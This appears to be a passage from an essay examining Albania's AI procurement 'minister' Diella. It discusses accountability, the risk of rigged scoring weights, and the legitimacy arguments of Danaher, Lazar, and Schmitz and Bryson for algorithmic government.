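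The influence the cousins lose would therefore pass to whoever writes the requirements and configures the system. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, told El País that if the institutions deploying AI lack integrity, it may become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse. A corrupt configuration could spoil tenders across the whole country, rather than in just one ministry as a corrupt official can. But one set of rules is easier to watch than hundreds of officials. If the government published the weights before firms bid and kept a permanent record of every change, a rigged weighting would at least leave evidence.

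Another limit is that even an honest evaluator can only assess the bids it receives. If someone did threaten the entrepreneur in the AKSHI case into withdrawing, the only sign in any scoring system would have been one fewer bidder. To show Albania's progress, Rama says that directly negotiated procedures with no prior notice fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that only 23.5% of contracts attract a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If accurate, these are real improvements, and Albania made them without AI evaluating bids. But the figures have the same limit, because three firms that have agreed in advance who will win still count as three bidders.

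Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in the law of the Western Balkans at King's College London, thinks it is too early to assess Diella properly. He told El País that Diella's purpose is to detect irregularities among bidding firms and check whether they qualify, and that people should judge it by that. The argument that a machine is impartial is also strongest for this narrower job.

### Whom would the police arrest?

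Democratic Party politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated fraud, and suggested "the programmer?" The answer is fairly simple for fraud, because someone who takes a bribe to change a weighting is as guilty as someone who takes one to change a score sheet, although investigators may find it harder to identify the person.

An honest mistake is harder to deal with. If the software misreads a registry and excludes a firm that has paid its taxes, nobody deserves arrest, but the firm should be able to get the decision reversed. The state should also be responsible for the mistake, as Judge McMahon held that the US government was responsible for ChatGPT's classifications.

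Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility gets lost between people and machines. They argue that ethics sinks result from badly designed institutions or technology, and that AI does not inevitably create them. They would let a public body use AI only if clear lines of human accountability remain, the people whose work the AI supports can verify that it works correctly, and it doesn't damage the body's ability to carry out the law and provide long-term stability.

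Their account of bureaucracy explains why "minister" is an unfortunate title for software. Officials follow the law partly because they can lose their jobs or their freedom if they don't, and each answers to a superior, in a chain that ends with people voters can remove. Ministers link that chain to parliament, whose members can question and dismiss a minister who awards a bad contract. Penalties have no effect on Diella, so parliament can hold someone accountable for its decisions only if Rama answers for them. Because he has told everyone that Diella is incorruptible, he has an obvious excuse not to.

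### Danaher and Lazar on government by algorithm

Suppose the system picked the best bid every time. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a government relying on such a system could still lose legitimacy. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure or make the decisions. He holds that people must be able to take part in a legitimate procedure and understand it, and that relying on algorithms tends to make both harder because people can't follow how complex systems reach their results. The argument extends Estlund's objection from rule by experts to rule by algorithms. Danaher was also pessimistic about remedies, because governments will find useful systems hard to give up, and having a person review the output doesn't help much if she can't understand it either.

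The argument about participation has only limited force against Diella. Citizens now take part in procurement by electing the parliament that writes the procurement law, not by scoring bids for roads, and they would still elect that parliament if Diella scored the bids. A system that decided which towns should get roads would take away much more of their say.

The greater worry is whether bidders can understand a decision, though this depends on how the government builds the system. Anyone can check the totals in the road example by hand. If a language model instead gave a firm's construction method 70 points out of 100, it could supply a page of reasons, but those reasons might not be what produced the mark, and a losing firm would have no way to tell.

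In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that the powerful must explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them, to the community as well as to the person affected. He reasons that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those who hold power over them have the right to it and use it legitimately. For the road contract, officials would have to do more than tell firm A that it lost by 82 points to 86. A journalist should be able to find out who set the weight for price at 70%, whether anyone changed it after the bids came in, and which official could have refused the result.

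Lazar also asks whether power is in the right hands. Rama has a stronger claim to it than the private companies Lazar worries about, because Albanians elected him and parliament can remove him. But the plan would run tenders from across the state through one system that the prime minister is responsible for, and his own government's contracts are among those most in need of checking. It would be better for an independent body to approve the weights and keep the record of changes.

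The best reply to Danaher and Lazar is to compare Diella with Albania's actual officials rather than ideal ones. When an official awards a contract to a relative, the losing firms also receive written reasons that aren't the real ones, and voters can't understand or take part in a decision made in private. A corrupt tender is therefore already illegitimate by both philosophers' standards. A system that recorded every step could make procurement easier to understand than it is now.

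I think this reply works for fetching records and applying a published formula. For anything less mechanical, it relies on promises about a system that doesn't exist yet. Rama said in the Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements* that any interested party would be able to audit Diella at every step, and that the process would still meet the procurement law's documentation rules. In November he added that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand. That would be a serious safeguard if the losing bidders received the full record in time to appeal, and if the reviewer could reproduce the score and overturn the award.

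The same software could provide all of these benefits without being called a minister. It could fetch the certificates and apply the weights, and a named official could sign each award.
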